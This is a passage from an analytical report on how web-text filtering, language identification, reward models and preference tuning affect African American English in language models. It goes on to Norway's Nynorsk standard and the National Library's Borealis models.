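A language identifier compares a page's letter sequences with samples of known languages, then gives the most likely language and a confidence score. C4 includes only pages that scored at least 99 percent for English, a threshold that allows little unusual spelling.

Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, tested a common language identifier on tweets. It labelled 13.2 percent of the tweets associated with African Americans as something other than English, against 7.6 percent of those associated with white Americans. Most of the rejected tweets that the researchers sampled were in English. They argued that African American English is a dialect of American English, so a tool that sorts text by major world language should call it English. *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (2017) proposed a fairness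 test that requires an identifier to be equally accurate for both groups. Short texts are harder to identify, so the gap may be smaller for full web pages than for tweets.

Language identifiers also mistake smaller languages for more prominent relatives, which is one of the most frequent errors in web collections, according to *CHALIS* (2026). Some text could be either language, such as *Je to obrovský problém* ("It is a huge problem"), which is correct in both Czech and Slovak.

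A language identifier cannot correctly label a variety that is not on its list. In *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) describe building a web collection that covers more than 1,000 languages, and warn that pages in an unlisted language will either be dropped or be labeled as another language. They chose GlotLID, an identifier with 1,880 labels, and set a separate confidence threshold for each language because identifiers are less certain about languages with close relatives.

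Even when a language identifier has a label for a variety, it may find no text in it. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), a collection of Somali text, also used GlotLID, which has a label for Maay Maay, a variety from southern Somalia, but found none among 1,077,804 documents. Its builders suggest that people mostly speak Maay Maay and rarely write it online, that their sources had already filtered it out, and that GlotLID may miss it in news-style text. They can't tell how much each contributed. They went further than most builders by labelling the collection "Standard Somali only" and planning to gather Maay Maay separately.

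Language identification tools remain unreliable on real web text. Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026), in *CommonLID*, had native speakers label lines in 109 language varieties and then tested eight tools. On the languages each tool covers, average F1 scores ranged from 44 to 79 out of 100. F1 falls when a tool misses text in a language or wrongly includes text from another.

Better tools would help. *What Language is This?* (2026) presents a method that raised F1 from 53 to 72 on a test of closely related varieties. But native speakers themselves sometimes disagree about the right label. In Ortiz Suarez and colleagues' project, they gave two different labels to about 2,000 lines, and for 1,218 of them, both labels were varieties of Arabic. A program that must pick one label per page will make a choice that competent speakers would dispute.

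### Newer filters

*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest audit of a dialect in training text so far. It covers African American English in twelve open collections of mostly English text, including one filtered for educational value. In that kind of filtering, a large language model grades sample pages for educational value, and a smaller classifier trained on those grades scores the rest.

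| Collection | Main filtering | Share of pages in AAE |
|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | Light | 0.18% |
| C4 before the blocklist | Rules and language identification | 0.11% |
| C4 | The same, plus the blocklist | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | Rules and language identification | 0.03% |
| DCLM-Baseline | Rules, plus a learned quality filter | 0.01% |
| FineWeb-Edu | FineWeb's, plus a filter for educational value | 0.0009% |

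The two C4 rows show that the blocklist removed more than a third of AAE pages, but only about one page in 900 was in AAE even before that step. Most of the shortage came from earlier steps, or from how little AAE people publish on websites. The educational filter had a much larger effect. The share of AAE in FineWeb-Edu, which is selected from FineWeb, is about thirty times smaller than in FineWeb.

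Deas and colleagues also ran 16 filters on equal numbers of web pages in AAE and in the English associated with white Americans. Thirteen gave AAE lower scores. Two of the three exceptions were trained with Wikipedia as their example of good text, so using formal reference text doesn't always count against a dialect, contrary to what the bus example implies. The result depends on the whole design of the filter, so a builder has to test it.

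All of these figures, including Dodge and colleagues' 42 percent, depend on a dialect classifier that often mislabels pages as AAE. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers of AAE to check about a thousand of the C4 pages it had flagged, and fewer than half contained any recognisable AAE. The classifier did worst on the pages it was most confident about, getting only 23 percent right. Many of the flagged pages were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The true share of AAE is therefore probably lower than the table shows, and some of the pages the filters removed were junk.

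The native speakers thought that about half of the pages with genuine AAE features in the finished C4 were unlikely to be by someone who spoke AAE. Some came from companies imitating the dialect in advertisements. A model trained on these pages learns a caricature of AAE, and looser filters would let in more of them.

Most of the filters gave higher scores to transcripts of ordinary conversation by AAE speakers than to song lyrics and tweets. But few such transcripts are online, and Deas and colleagues suspect that the choice of sources may matter more than the filter.

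Outside English, there seems to be no comparable audit of what quality filters do to a language's dialects. The closest is the Somali count of zero, which concerns language identification rather than quality filtering. Newer multilingual filters still learn from examples people choose. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), training a filter on all the available examples of good text did not consistently beat training it on a curated sample. The curators' choices determine whether a filter trained on such a sample learns from any good text in a dialect.

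### Better results, but on tests in the standard

Builders can fairly reply that filtering produces better models. Penedo and colleagues trained models on nine languages with and without each step of their recipe, and kept the steps that raised test scores. *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy was 6 percent higher with the highest-quality text than with the lowest. In *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), German models trained several times on a small, strictly filtered collection beat models trained once on a larger, more loosely filtered one.

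The tests behind these results are mostly written in the standard variety. Deas and colleagues note that popular English benchmarks come from sources such as academic exams and video captions, which are unlikely to contain AAE. Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, cites earlier work showing that two of the best-known English test suites cover a narrow range of American English. Tests in other languages are often translations. Penedo and colleagues complain that many are machine-translated, and they kept only 84 of the 197 they tried. The bilingual study also used translated tests, and both human and machine translators normally write in the standard variety.

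A builder could therefore delete every dialect page and see no drop in the scores. The scores still matter to dialect speakers, who also want a model that can answer medical questions and do arithmetic. But the scores can't show whether a filter has damaged the model's ability to understand or write a dialect.

Strict filtering may also be a habit from a time when computing power was scarcer. Mohri and colleagues trained models on unfiltered web text and on five filtered versions of it. Small models did better with the filters, but models with 330 million parameters or more did best without any, given enough training. The researchers tested how well the models predicted clean English text, so the discarded pages helped the larger models even with standard English. For all of Common Crawl, they estimate that training without filters would become the better choice at around 10^30 operations,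 about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs to date.

A national collection is far smaller, and the break-even point comes sooner with less text. In Mohri and colleagues' experiments, unfiltered text began to give better results than filtered text after a billion-parameter model had gone through a 670-million-token sample about once, or a 10-billion-token sample about ten times. AMÁLIA is a larger model, with 5.8 billion tokens of filtered archive text. A project of that size might be able to use a much looser filter without making its model worse.

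The German result appears to point the other way, but that study compared several passes through strictly filtered text with a single pass through loosely filtered text. Mohri and colleagues repeated the loosely filtered text as well. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) takes a middle position, arguing that filtering helps by removing bad text at scale and that small, select collections lack diversity. A builder who accepts that has a reason to remove spam and keep most of the rest. None of these studies tested a dialect, so it is still a guess that looser filters would help a model handle one.

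### From web pages to newspapers, laws and library books

The findings about African American English and about writers' wealth, occupations and locations all concern English web text. The filters come from commercial English models such as GPT-3 and from similar open projects. The biggest companies keep their current training text secret, so the evidence is indirect even for their models.

A national collection of newspapers, laws and library books would contain little dialect for a filter to remove. Laws contain none, newspapers print a little in quotations and humorous columns, and libraries hold some novels, plays and folk tales that use it. Editors and publishers left most dialect out long before anyone trained a filter. Switching off the filter would therefore bring back very little, and dialect could be even scarcer in the collection than it is on the web.

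The builders would also have to use a filter that marks dialect down. If they trust the library's selection, they may not use a learned quality filter, and the dialect novels would stay. If they train one on the national newspapers, those novels could fare as badly as the second post about the bus. Language identification poses a similar risk to any dialect that has no label of its own or that the program misidentifies as a neighbouring language.

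A national model rarely learns from a national collection alone. One that starts from an existing model, as AMÁLIA did, also inherits the effects of the filters applied to that model's web text.

Builders could check their own filters with only a few hundred texts, each written in both the standard and a dialect, by counting how many of each version get through. National institutions may be better placed than web companies to make up a shortage of dialect text. Many libraries and archives hold recorded interviews with dialect speakers, and transcripts of these interviews would supply the kind of everyday speech that Deas and colleagues rarely found online.

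## African American English: what preference tuning does to a dialect

Web filters leave a model little African American English (AAE) to learn from, but several more stages of training follow before anyone talks to the model. Preference tuning gets much of the blame for how models treat the dialect because people's tastes shape the model most directly at that stage. Researchers have studied AAE at every stage from the tokenizer to the finished chatbot, so it is a good case for testing whether preference tuning deserves that blame.

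### The size of the dialect gap

*Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (Lin, Mao and colleagues, 2024) introduced ReDial, a set of 1,216 questions in standard English, each paired with a version in AAE. The questions come from seven existing tests of programming, mathematics, logic and planning. Thirteen AAE speakers rewrote them to sound natural while keeping every number and condition, then checked each other's work. Every question has a known right answer, so the score does not depend on anyone's opinion of a model's style.

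On average, the models answered 59.7 percent of the standard questions correctly and 52.9 percent of the AAE ones. GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, fell from 83.2 to 71.6 percent. Most of that loss came from planning questions, which ask how long a set of tasks will take when some can run at the same time. Its score on those questions fell from 78.3 to 31.2 percent. When the prompt told GPT-4o to think step by step, the overall loss shrank to about four points.

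*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) corrected mistakes in ReDial, rebuilt it with 1,200 questions and tested eight newer models on it. All eight still did worse in AAE, by 1.5 to 5.7 percentage points. The table gives results for models that reasoned step by step. The last column shows how many more wrong answers each model gave in AAE than in standard English.

| Model | Version of the test | Correct, standard | Correct, AAE | Increase in wrong answers |
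|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 82.6% | 78.4% | 24% |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 2024 | 89.2% | 86.6% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2024 | 75.9% | 71.1% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2026 | 73.7% | 69.3% | 17% |
| Qwen 27B (Alibaba) | 2026 | 92.3% | 87.9% | 57% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 2026 | 91.1% | 88.0% | 35% |

The two versions of the test differ, but Llama 3.1 70B's score fell by nearly the same amount on both, so a rough comparison is fair. Although the gap for GPT-5.5 is only three points, someone who writes in AAE still gets about a third more wrong answers. Newer models make fewer mistakes for everybody, but the percentage increase in errors for AAE speakers has not clearly shrunk.

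Some of the errors are misreadings. When AAE speakers wrote "you gon' write a python function" followed by the name the function should have, GPT-4o took this as a general remark and ignored the name. Lin and colleagues added typing errors to the standard questions until they were as hard to predict as the AAE ones, and the larger models still did worse on AAE, so unfamiliar spelling doesn't fully explain the errors. Telling a model to rewrite the question in standard English before answering raised its AAE scores, but they stayed below its scores on standard questions without that step. The extra step also made the answers longer and therefore more expensive.

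They also generated AAE with a program that inserts known features of its grammar into standard sentences. Its versions lowered scores less than those written by people. The program can produce *ain't nobody*, but would not turn "encode the answer" into "wrap it up", as one human writer did. Tests that rely on such programs may therefore underestimate how much trouble models have with real AAE.

### The tokenizer and pretraining

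ReDial tests finished models, so it can't show which stage of training produces the gap. Yang looked for its origin by following paired texts through each stage.

A tokenizer may keep *building* whole but split *buildin'* into three pieces. In a collection of paired tweets, the AAE versions needed about 0.07 more tokens per word, or roughly 70 more per 1,000 words. The increase is real but small, and not all other varieties show it. Rule-generated versions of Indian and Singaporean English needed fewer tokens than standard English.

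Yang tested whether uneven splitting causes the wrong answers by making nine models read ReDial one character at a time. This splits both versions of a question into equally small pieces, so any gap caused by uneven splitting should close. The gap widened in five models and narrowed in four, with no significant change overall. However, the experiment bypassed the usual tokenizer only when the models answered. All nine had learned English through that tokenizer, and uneven splitting during training could have left them worse at interpreting AAE words.

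For pretraining, Yang compared gradients. A text's gradient is the list of small changes to a model's parameters that would make the text more predictable. The cosine similarity of two gradients is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if their directions have nothing in common. If a model learned mainly from content, the gradients for the standard and AAE versions of one question should point in nearly the same direction. Their average similarity was 0.35, lower than the 0.57 average for two unrelated questions in standard English.

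Form therefore affects these gradients more than content does, but this is not peculiar to AAE. Deleting 15 percent of the characters in a standard question gave a similarity of 0.36, and alternating capital and small letters gave 0.29. The unrelated standard questions also share an exam's tone and format, which probably raises their similarity. AAE does differ in its effect on accuracy, which it lowered by about three points, whereas none of the scrambled or translated versions in the same comparison lowered it by more than 1.2.

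Yang's measurements show that base models predict AAE less well than standard English even before preference tuning. A typical next token in an AAE question received a little over half the probability of one in the standard version. Because Yang trained no models, the measurements cannot show the gap forming during training.

### Fine-tuning before preference tuning

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, tested open models before and after the later stages of training. They did not include AAE. They used transcripts of a guessing game in which American, Indian and Nigerian players gave a partner hints about a secret word. Each transcript stopped just before the right guess, and the model had to name the word.

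The base models named about 5 to 8 percent of the words, with a difference of roughly one percentage point between the varieties of English. After tuning, the difference grew to as much as 17.1 points, most of which appeared during supervised fine-tuning. In one version of Mistral, this stage raised accuracy by 29.3 points for American English, 20.3 for Nigerian and 15.2 for Indian. Preference tuning then changed accuracy much less, though it gave one model, Zephyr, a further significant gain on American English.

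The model improved for all three groups. The small initial difference between them may also be misleading, because a model that fails more than 90% of the time can't do much worse for any group. By teaching the model to play the game, fine-tuning may have exposed an inequality that pretraining had already created.

*DiaLLM* (Painter, Srirag and colleagues, 2026) made a more controlled comparison, using Australian, Indian and Northern British English. The researchers gave three small models extra pretraining on 18 varieties of English, then tuned them in several ways. The extra pretraining and the fine-tuning accounted for most of the change on dialect tests. Preference tuning usually moved those scores only slightly, but it visibly changed what the models wrote. If the same holds for AAE, preference tuning should affect a model's voice more than its understanding.

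### Reward models: a steady penalty or an unstable one

Preference tuning often relies on a reward model to score candidate answers. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models using RewardBench, a public set of prompts, each paired with a better and a worse answer. They removed the programming questions and automatically converted the remaining 1,843 examples into AAE, using ten grammar rules and ten spelling rules.

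The reward models picked the better answer less often in AAE, by four percentage points on average. All 17 did worse, 12 of them significantly. When the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one model scored a refusal higher than an answer that supplied a PIN. After the rules changed the prompt to "What my partner iPhone PIN?" and adapted the answers, the same model scored the answer with the PIN higher.

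Mire and colleagues then kept the prompt in AAE and compared the same answer in AAE and in standard English. All 17 reward models scored the standard English answer higher, by 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations. They also scored it higher when the prompt was in standard English. By this test, a model gets less reward for answering AAE users in AAE, which steers it towards standard English whichever dialect the user writes in.

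Yang's results are much less uniform. Yang gave ten reward models the correct answer to a ReDial question twice, once after the standard question and once after the AAE version, and defined the gap as

Δr = r(standard question, answer) − r(AAE question, answer)

Here r is the score. A positive gap means that the same answer scores higher when the question is in standard English than when it is in AAE, and a negative gap means the reverse.

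The gap differed significantly from zero in eight of the ten reward models, but its direction varied. Averaged over all ten, it was +0.43 for programming questions, +0.04 for mathematics (too small to distinguish from zero), −0.08 for logic, and −0.14 for planning. Even the largest of these effects was small compared with the ordinary variation in scores.

Two reward models from the research institute Ai2 show a particularly sharp reversal. The mean gap was +0.41 for the one built on the base version of Llama 8B and −0.19 for the one built on Meta's instruction-tuned version. The comparison suggests that the starting model matters, but because it involves two separate reward models, it doesn't show one model's gap changing sign during tuning. A larger Ai2 reward model, also built on an instruction-tuned Llama, had a gap of only +0.03.

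Mire and colleagues found a penalty in every reward model they tested, while Yang found an inconsistent one. The reward models and tasks differ, since RewardBench contains many ordinary chat and safety questions and ReDial consists of problems with one right answer. But the results conflict mainly because Yang changed the dialect of the question, while Mire and colleagues, in their test of steering, changed the dialect of the answer.

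Preference tuning compares answers to the same question, and only the difference between their scores counts. If putting a question in AAE lowers the score of every possible answer by 0.41, the difference between any two scores stays the same, and tuning pushes the model in the same direction. The reward model also learns from raters' choices between answers to the same question. These choices do little to constrain the general level of scores from one question to the next, so it is not surprising that this level drifts up for one topic and down for another.

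Yang may be right to conclude that reward models are too unstable to correct the gaps left by pretraining, but the gap in Yang's formula is weak evidence about whether tuning pushes a model away from AAE. The test that gives two answers to one AAE prompt is much closer to what happens in tuning, and it produced the same result for all 17 reward models.

A weakness of that test is that its AAE was computer-generated. When Mire and colleagues scored 2,365 pairs of texts that people had written, the consistent penalty disappeared. Six reward models scored standard English higher, nine scored AAE higher, and two showed no significant difference. These results don't refute the main finding, because the texts were mostly tweets with no prompt before them, unlike a reward model's usual input. But the reward models in the first test may have been partly penalizing awkward writing, since AAE speakers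 had rated the output of the spelling rules as only moderately natural, at 3.01 out of 5.

Lin and colleagues found that rule-made AAE is easier for models than real AAE, but this does not settle the matter, because they tested whether models can solve problems, and a text can be easy to follow and still read badly. Mire and colleagues call for AAE speakers to write paired answers to ordinary prompts. Until somebody does that, it is reasonable to believe that reward models favour standard answers, but not to trust the reported size of the effect much.

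Reward models also seem unlikely to simply penalize AAE vocabulary. Yang had them score single words and word fragments as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, and those found only in AAE texts scored higher than those found only in standard texts. The standard list included "Calculate" and "regardless", which are poor answers in any dialect.

A reward model's bias does not always reach the language model. Ryan and colleagues examined a reward model that scored the United States above nearly every other country on questions such as which has the best flag. The language model tuned with it still ranked countries much as its base model had. They suspect that the tuning data rarely included such questions. AAE is also rare in that data.

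### What tuned models write

Comparing a model's replies before and after tuning shows more directly what tuning does. Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Answering in the User's Variety* for ten open model lineages whose developers had released the intermediate versions. They used 287 requests, each in standard English and in six other varieties. In one AAE request, the user mentions a sister "who keep dragging me to the movies". A reply that matched the user would say "who keep dragging you" instead of the standard "who keeps dragging you".

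The convergence ratio is how much more AAE a model writes in reply to the AAE requests than to the standard versions, divided by how much more AAE the AAE requests themselves contain. The ratio is 1 if the replies differ as much as the requests do, and 0 if the model uses the same amount of AAE in both sets of replies. Phrases that the model copies from the request do not count.

In OLMo-2-7B, one of the open models, the ratio for British spelling was 0.171 before any tuning, 0.120 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.058 after preference tuning. For AAE it was only 0.022 at the start and close to zero after fine-tuning. Preference tuning made replies less responsive to an informal style in all ten lineages, and to British spelling in nine. It could hardly reduce their responsiveness to AAE, which was already close to zero.

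The tuned models could still produce the dialect. When prompted to write in the user's own variety, OLMo-2-7B used AAE features at 57 percent of the rate in genuine AAE text, compared with about 1 percent by default. The Portuguese test showed the same gap between what models could produce and what they produced by default. However, a count of features is a poor measure of quality, and Kou and colleagues cite earlier evidence that chatbots asked to imitate a dialect produce more stereotypes.

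Five commercial chatbots also wrote almost no AAE in reply to AAE. But they answered Nigerian Pidgin partly in Pidgin, with ratios from 0.116 to 0.502, well above those of any tuned open model. Chatbots can evidently match a stigmatised variety without instructions, though nobody outside the companies knows why these match Pidgin and not AAE.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) measures which continuation of a text is more probable under a model. After the words "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of six tuned models assigned a higher probability to "I'm going to stay in my room" than to "Imma stay in my room". Across 17,479 tweets, standard continuations were more predictable for all six, even when the tweet began in AAE. This tendency was strongest with double negatives such as *ain't nobody*. However, another language model wrote the standard versions, and its text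 may be easier for other models to predict than a person's tweet. The experiment also includes no base models, so it cannot separate the effect of preference tuning from that of earlier training.

Even if every reply looks standard, training could still treat the varieties differently. All ten lineages that Kou and colleagues followed use direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The researchers compared how much preference tuning had changed the probability of a standard reply and of the same reply in the user's variety. They then subtracted the same comparison for a user who had written in standard English.

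By this measure, tuning worked against matching AAE in nine of the ten lineages. In OLMo-2-7B the effect was slightly under 2 percent of probability per token, which compounds over a long reply. After an adjustment for how likely each reply was before tuning, tuning in all ten lineages favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching AAE and Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore.

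That last result calls for some caution because the researchers chose the adjusted comparison after seeing part of the data. In their preregistered analysis, the effect was in the same direction in nine lineages but statistically clear in only two. Supervised fine-tuning showed the same contrast, so preference tuning continued an existing tendency.

Raters also probably did not vote AAE down consciously, since only 0.81 percent of the prompts in OLMo-2-7B's preference data contained recognisable dialect features. Kou and colleagues attribute the tilt to these few examples. It could also be a side effect of thousands of choices in which raters, human or machine, favoured polished prose without seeing any dialect.

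### Prejudice that remains after tuning

A model can answer an AAE speaker's question correctly and still associate the dialect with bad traits. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 models for this with the matched guise, a method from sociolinguistics. In the original method, listeners hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers' characters. The researchers instead put tweets into prompts that never mentioned race, such as "a person who says … tends to be", and measured the probability of adjectives like "lazy" or "intelligent" as the next word. Many of the tweets came in pairs with the same meaning, one in AAE and one in standard English.

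The models associated AAE with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where a tweet was the only evidence, they chose conviction in 68.7 percent of cases when the tweet was in AAE and 62.1 percent when it was in standard English. When the prompt stated that the defendant had committed murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7 percent of cases for AAE and 22.8 percent for standard English. The same models had far more favourable associations when the prompt asked about African Americans explicitly.

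To see what human feedback changes, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained without it, with the later GPT-3.5. They rated the adjectives from −2 (very negative) to +2 (very positive). When the models were asked explicitly about African Americans, the average rose from 0.22 to 1.05. For the associations triggered by dialect alone, the change from −1.15 to −1.03 was not significant. Feedback had improved what the model said about African Americans when they were named, but apparently had not changed its associations with their dialect.

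Hofmann and colleagues describe this as human feedback widening the gap between open and hidden prejudice. That is accurate, but the gap widened because the open stereotypes became more favorable, and the result does not prove that feedback made the hidden ones worse. The comparison also used only nine prompts and two models that differ in more than human feedback, so it could have missed a modest change in either direction.

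More recent work has extended the finding beyond jobs and trials. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, found hidden dialect bias in housing judgements, and included Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin as well as AAE. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) has models rate tweet writers on a scale, and finds more bias when the models see both dialects at once. This matters to anyone who uses a model to rank applicants. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) compares users who reveal their background through dialect with users who state it in a profile, and suggests that tuning suppresses the reaction to the stated identity but leaves the reaction to dialect intact. This agrees with the comparison of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

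### Can preference data bring a dialect back?

The evidence supports only some of the criticisms of preference tuning. Tuning makes models less responsive to a user's own way of writing, and this effect seems slightly stronger for AAE than for British spelling. But base models already handle AAE poorly and rarely answer in it, so tuning cannot have caused most of either problem. Nobody has shown that tuning creates the accuracy gap or destroys the ability to write AAE. It does not appear to remove the hidden prejudice, and it may make that prejudice harder to notice because tuned models describe African Americans favorably. Developers who recruit more varied raters to serve dialect speakers would therefore be intervening late in training.

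Kou and colleagues tested whether preference data could make a model answer in the user's variety. They repeated the preference tuning of a small model, OLMo-2-1B, and added pairs in which an AAE or Singlish answer was preferred to the same answer in standard English. Adding 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 pairs had no detectable effect on dialect features that the pairs did not teach. With 60,000 pairs, a third of all the data, the convergence ratio for those features rose by 0.043 on average.

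At that dose the model also began to use dialect features when answering people who wrote in standard English. Its replies to Singlish speakers contained up to nine times as many of the trained features as the speakers' own requests. Kou and colleagues then designed preference pairs that penalise a reply for using too little of the user's dialect, too much of it, or any dialect at all when the user writes in standard English. This raised convergence with the user's dialect without detectably increasing dialect in replies to standard speakers, and the model followed instructions as well as before.

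An automated reward based on counting grammatical features misses much of what makes a dialect sound right, as did the rules that turned ReDial's questions into AAE. Painter and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise features of Australian, Indian and Northern British English and used its output as part of the reward. The tuning method that optimised most aggressively for this reward produced text with the fewest recognisable dialect markers, and people did not judge that text the most dialectal.

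Developers can also change how a model writes without changing its training. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* describes a method that computes the average difference between a model's internal activity on AAE and on standard text, then adds some of that difference back as the model writes. Three AAE speakers compared 200 continuations with and without the adjustment. They judged the adjusted text the better match for the dialect 73 percent of the time and the original 10 percent. They also found the adjusted text exaggerated less often than the original. The method draws out AAE that the model has already learned. It needs thousands of paired sentences, which few dialects have, and a service would still have to find out which users want answers in the dialect.

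## Norway: two official written standards and one that dominates the text

Because African American English has no official spelling or legal backing, Norway is a better test of how much official support helps a smaller variety inside a language model. Norwegian has two written standards, Bokmål and Nynorsk, which are equal under the law. Nynorsk, the smaller one, has its own dictionaries, schoolbooks and newspapers, and the government has told the builders of its national model to include it. But the text collected for the newest version of that model has about 22 words of Bokmål for every word of Nynorsk.

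### Two ways out of Danish

Denmark ruled Norway for about four centuries, until 1814, and by then Norwegians wrote Danish regardless of the dialect they spoke. Ivar Aasen, a self-taught linguist from a farm in the west, travelled the country in the 1840s collecting dialect words and grammar. He built a written standard from what the dialects had in common, favouring those of the west. The schoolmaster Knud Knudsen preferred to keep written Danish and gradually replace its Danish features with those of educated urban speech. Aasen's standard became Nynorsk ("new Norwegian"), and Knudsen's approach led to Bokmål ("book language"). Parliament gave the two equal status in 1885. In Haugen's model, Norway went through selection twice and kept both standards.

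Anyone who reads one standard can read the other. *NorEval* (2025), a set of tests for Norwegian language models, includes the instruction "Give a brief summary of the following text" as *Gi et kortfattet sammendrag av følgende tekst* in Bokmål and *Gje eit kortfatta samandrag av følgande tekst* in Nynorsk. In the 1940s about a third of schoolchildren had Nynorsk as their main written language. Today an estimated 10 to 15 percent of Norwegians use it, especially in the west.

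For much of the twentieth century, the government tried to merge the standards by allowing more and more forms from each in the other. It eventually gave up, but many of the optional forms remain. For instance, a Nynorsk writer can spell "to be" *vere* or *vera*, but should follow the same pattern throughout a text.

The Language Act of 2021 declares the standards equal and gives public bodies a particular duty to promote Nynorsk, because fewer people use it. State bodies must write at least a quarter of their public information in each standard, offer forms in both, and answer letters in the standard the sender used. Municipalities can pick one standard or declare themselves neutral. The state's language council, Språkrådet, checks whether central bodies comply, and its *Årsrapport 2025* describes Nynorsk as under strong pressure in schools, universities and the state itself.

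Bokmål and Nynorsk are norms for writing, and Norway has no official spoken standard. It is normal for members of parliament to speak the dialects of their home districts in the chamber. In 1878, when many French teachers were punishing pupils for the way they spoke at home, Norway's parliament decided that teachers should use the children's own spoken language as far as possible.

Many Norwegians also write their dialect in messages to friends. Someone from Tromsø who types the way she talks will write *æ veit ikkje* for "I don't know", which is *jeg vet ikke* in Bokmål and *eg veit ikkje* in Nynorsk. Her sentence is closer to Nynorsk, as expected of a standard Aasen built from dialects. But Nynorsk isn't her dialect either, and the Act gives her no right to an answer that uses *æ*.

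### The National Library's commission

The government commissioned the National Library to develop models in Bokmål, Nynorsk and the Sámi languages, and funded compensation for newspapers whose text was used, according to Digi.no's *Første språkmodeller trent på norske aviser*. The Sámi languages are those of Norway's indigenous people and are unrelated to Norwegian.

On 26 May the National Library of Norway (2026) announced Borealis, a family of models it had fine-tuned for Norwegian from Google's Gemma 3. The models come in five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The Library had so far used very little of the newspaper text, only in about 10,000 exercises in writing headlines and opening paragraphs.

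Two ministers attended a launch event on 10 August, and a preview of Borealis 2 followed on 21 August. The model card *borealis2-26b-a4b-preview*, from the Library's AI laboratory (NbAiLab), describes the preview as an experiment. The preview starts from Gemma 4, and its pretraining included newspaper text. In late November the Library still described the finished Borealis 2 models as forthcoming.

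The state pays 45 million kroner a year, roughly four million euros, for the right to train on the newspapers, according to Nygård-Hansen's (2026) commentary *Norge betalte for teksten, men grunnmodellen er Googles* ("Norway paid for the text, but the base model is Google's"). Wilfred Østgulen, the Library's IT director, said at the launch that Norway had to start from Google's open models to have any chance.

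Sigma2, the public body that supplies the computing power for the Borealis models, describes them as language policy as much as technology policy in *Norwegian language models Borealis and the compute behind it* (2026). Its chief executive opened her speech with the example of a ninth-grader who would soon be asking a chatbot for homework help on a school laptop and should get an answer in Norwegian. For more than one in ten Norwegians, that answer ought to be in Nynorsk.

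Nynorsk may also have an influential supporter at the Library. In *Norsk KI-modell skal slåss mot tek-gigantene*, Aas and Larsen (2026) name Åse Wetås as the National Librarian at the launch. She had signed the language council's report on 2025 as the council's director.

### Four percent of the text, a third of the training

NbAiLab published word counts for the Borealis 2 training text by language and source. The text contained 24.3 billion words of Bokmål and 1.11 billion of Nynorsk, so Nynorsk made up 4.4 percent of the Norwegian. Swedish and English each had more than twice as many words as Nynorsk, and Danish had four times as many.

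The share varies a great deal from source to source:

| Source | Bokmål, million words | Nynorsk, million words | Nynorsk share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages (HPLT) | 7,388 | 165 | 2.2% |
| Web pages (FineWeb-2) | 9,586 | 374 | 3.8% |
| Newspapers | 3,223 | 318 | 9.0% |
| State bodies' websites | 668 | 69 | 9.3% |
| Scanned library books | 221 | 46 | 17.2% |
| Wikipedia | 83 | 21 | 20.2% |

Nynorsk's share of the text on the open web is much smaller than its share of the population. The share is larger where institutions publish in Nynorsk or volunteers write an encyclopedia in it. A national collection therefore helps a second written standard more than it helps a dialect. The newspapers supplied 29 percent of the Nynorsk but only 13 percent of the Bokmål, so the 45 million kroner did proportionally more for Nynorsk.

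These counts depend on labels that presumably come from an automatic language identifier, and some are hard to believe. Only about one word in 1,600 of the parliamentary debates is labelled Nynorsk, although members can have their speeches printed in either standard. The program probably labelled each whole sitting by its majority standard, so the collection may contain somewhat more Nynorsk than the totals show.

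The team then repeated the Nynorsk text ten times, which brought it to 11.1 billion words, or 31 percent of the Norwegian text and 23 percent of all the text. Nynorsk's share is now well over twice its share of the population. The Library chose to raise it this high, and no commercial builder that uses web text in its existing proportions would arrive at such a figure.

Repetition has limits, since it gives each Nynorsk sentence more weight without adding new ones. Samuel, Mikhailov and colleagues faced the same problem when they built NorMistral at the University of Oslo, described in *Small Languages, Big Models* (2024). They had 24 billion words of Bokmål, 550 million of Nynorsk and 40 million of North Sámi. North Sámi is the largest Sámi language, with an estimated 15,000 to 25,000 speakers in Norway, Sweden and Finland. Earlier experiments had found that training a model on the same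 text four times does no noticeable harm. Samuel and colleagues repeated the smaller varieties more than that but stopped at sixteen passes, because a model trained on the same text too often starts to memorise it. Even sixteen passes would turn 550 million words into only 8.8 billion.

New text is better, and the supply has grown. The Library's collection has twice as many distinct words of Nynorsk as NorMistral's did. *NorwAI's Large Language Models* (Gulla, Liu and Zhang, 2026) reports that a third group, at the technical university in Trondheim, increased the Nynorsk share of its Norwegian text from 1.1 to 5.2 percent over successive collections between 2023 and 2025. The group's Sámi share rose from zero to 0.155 percent.

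### Six proofreaders and 68,635 words

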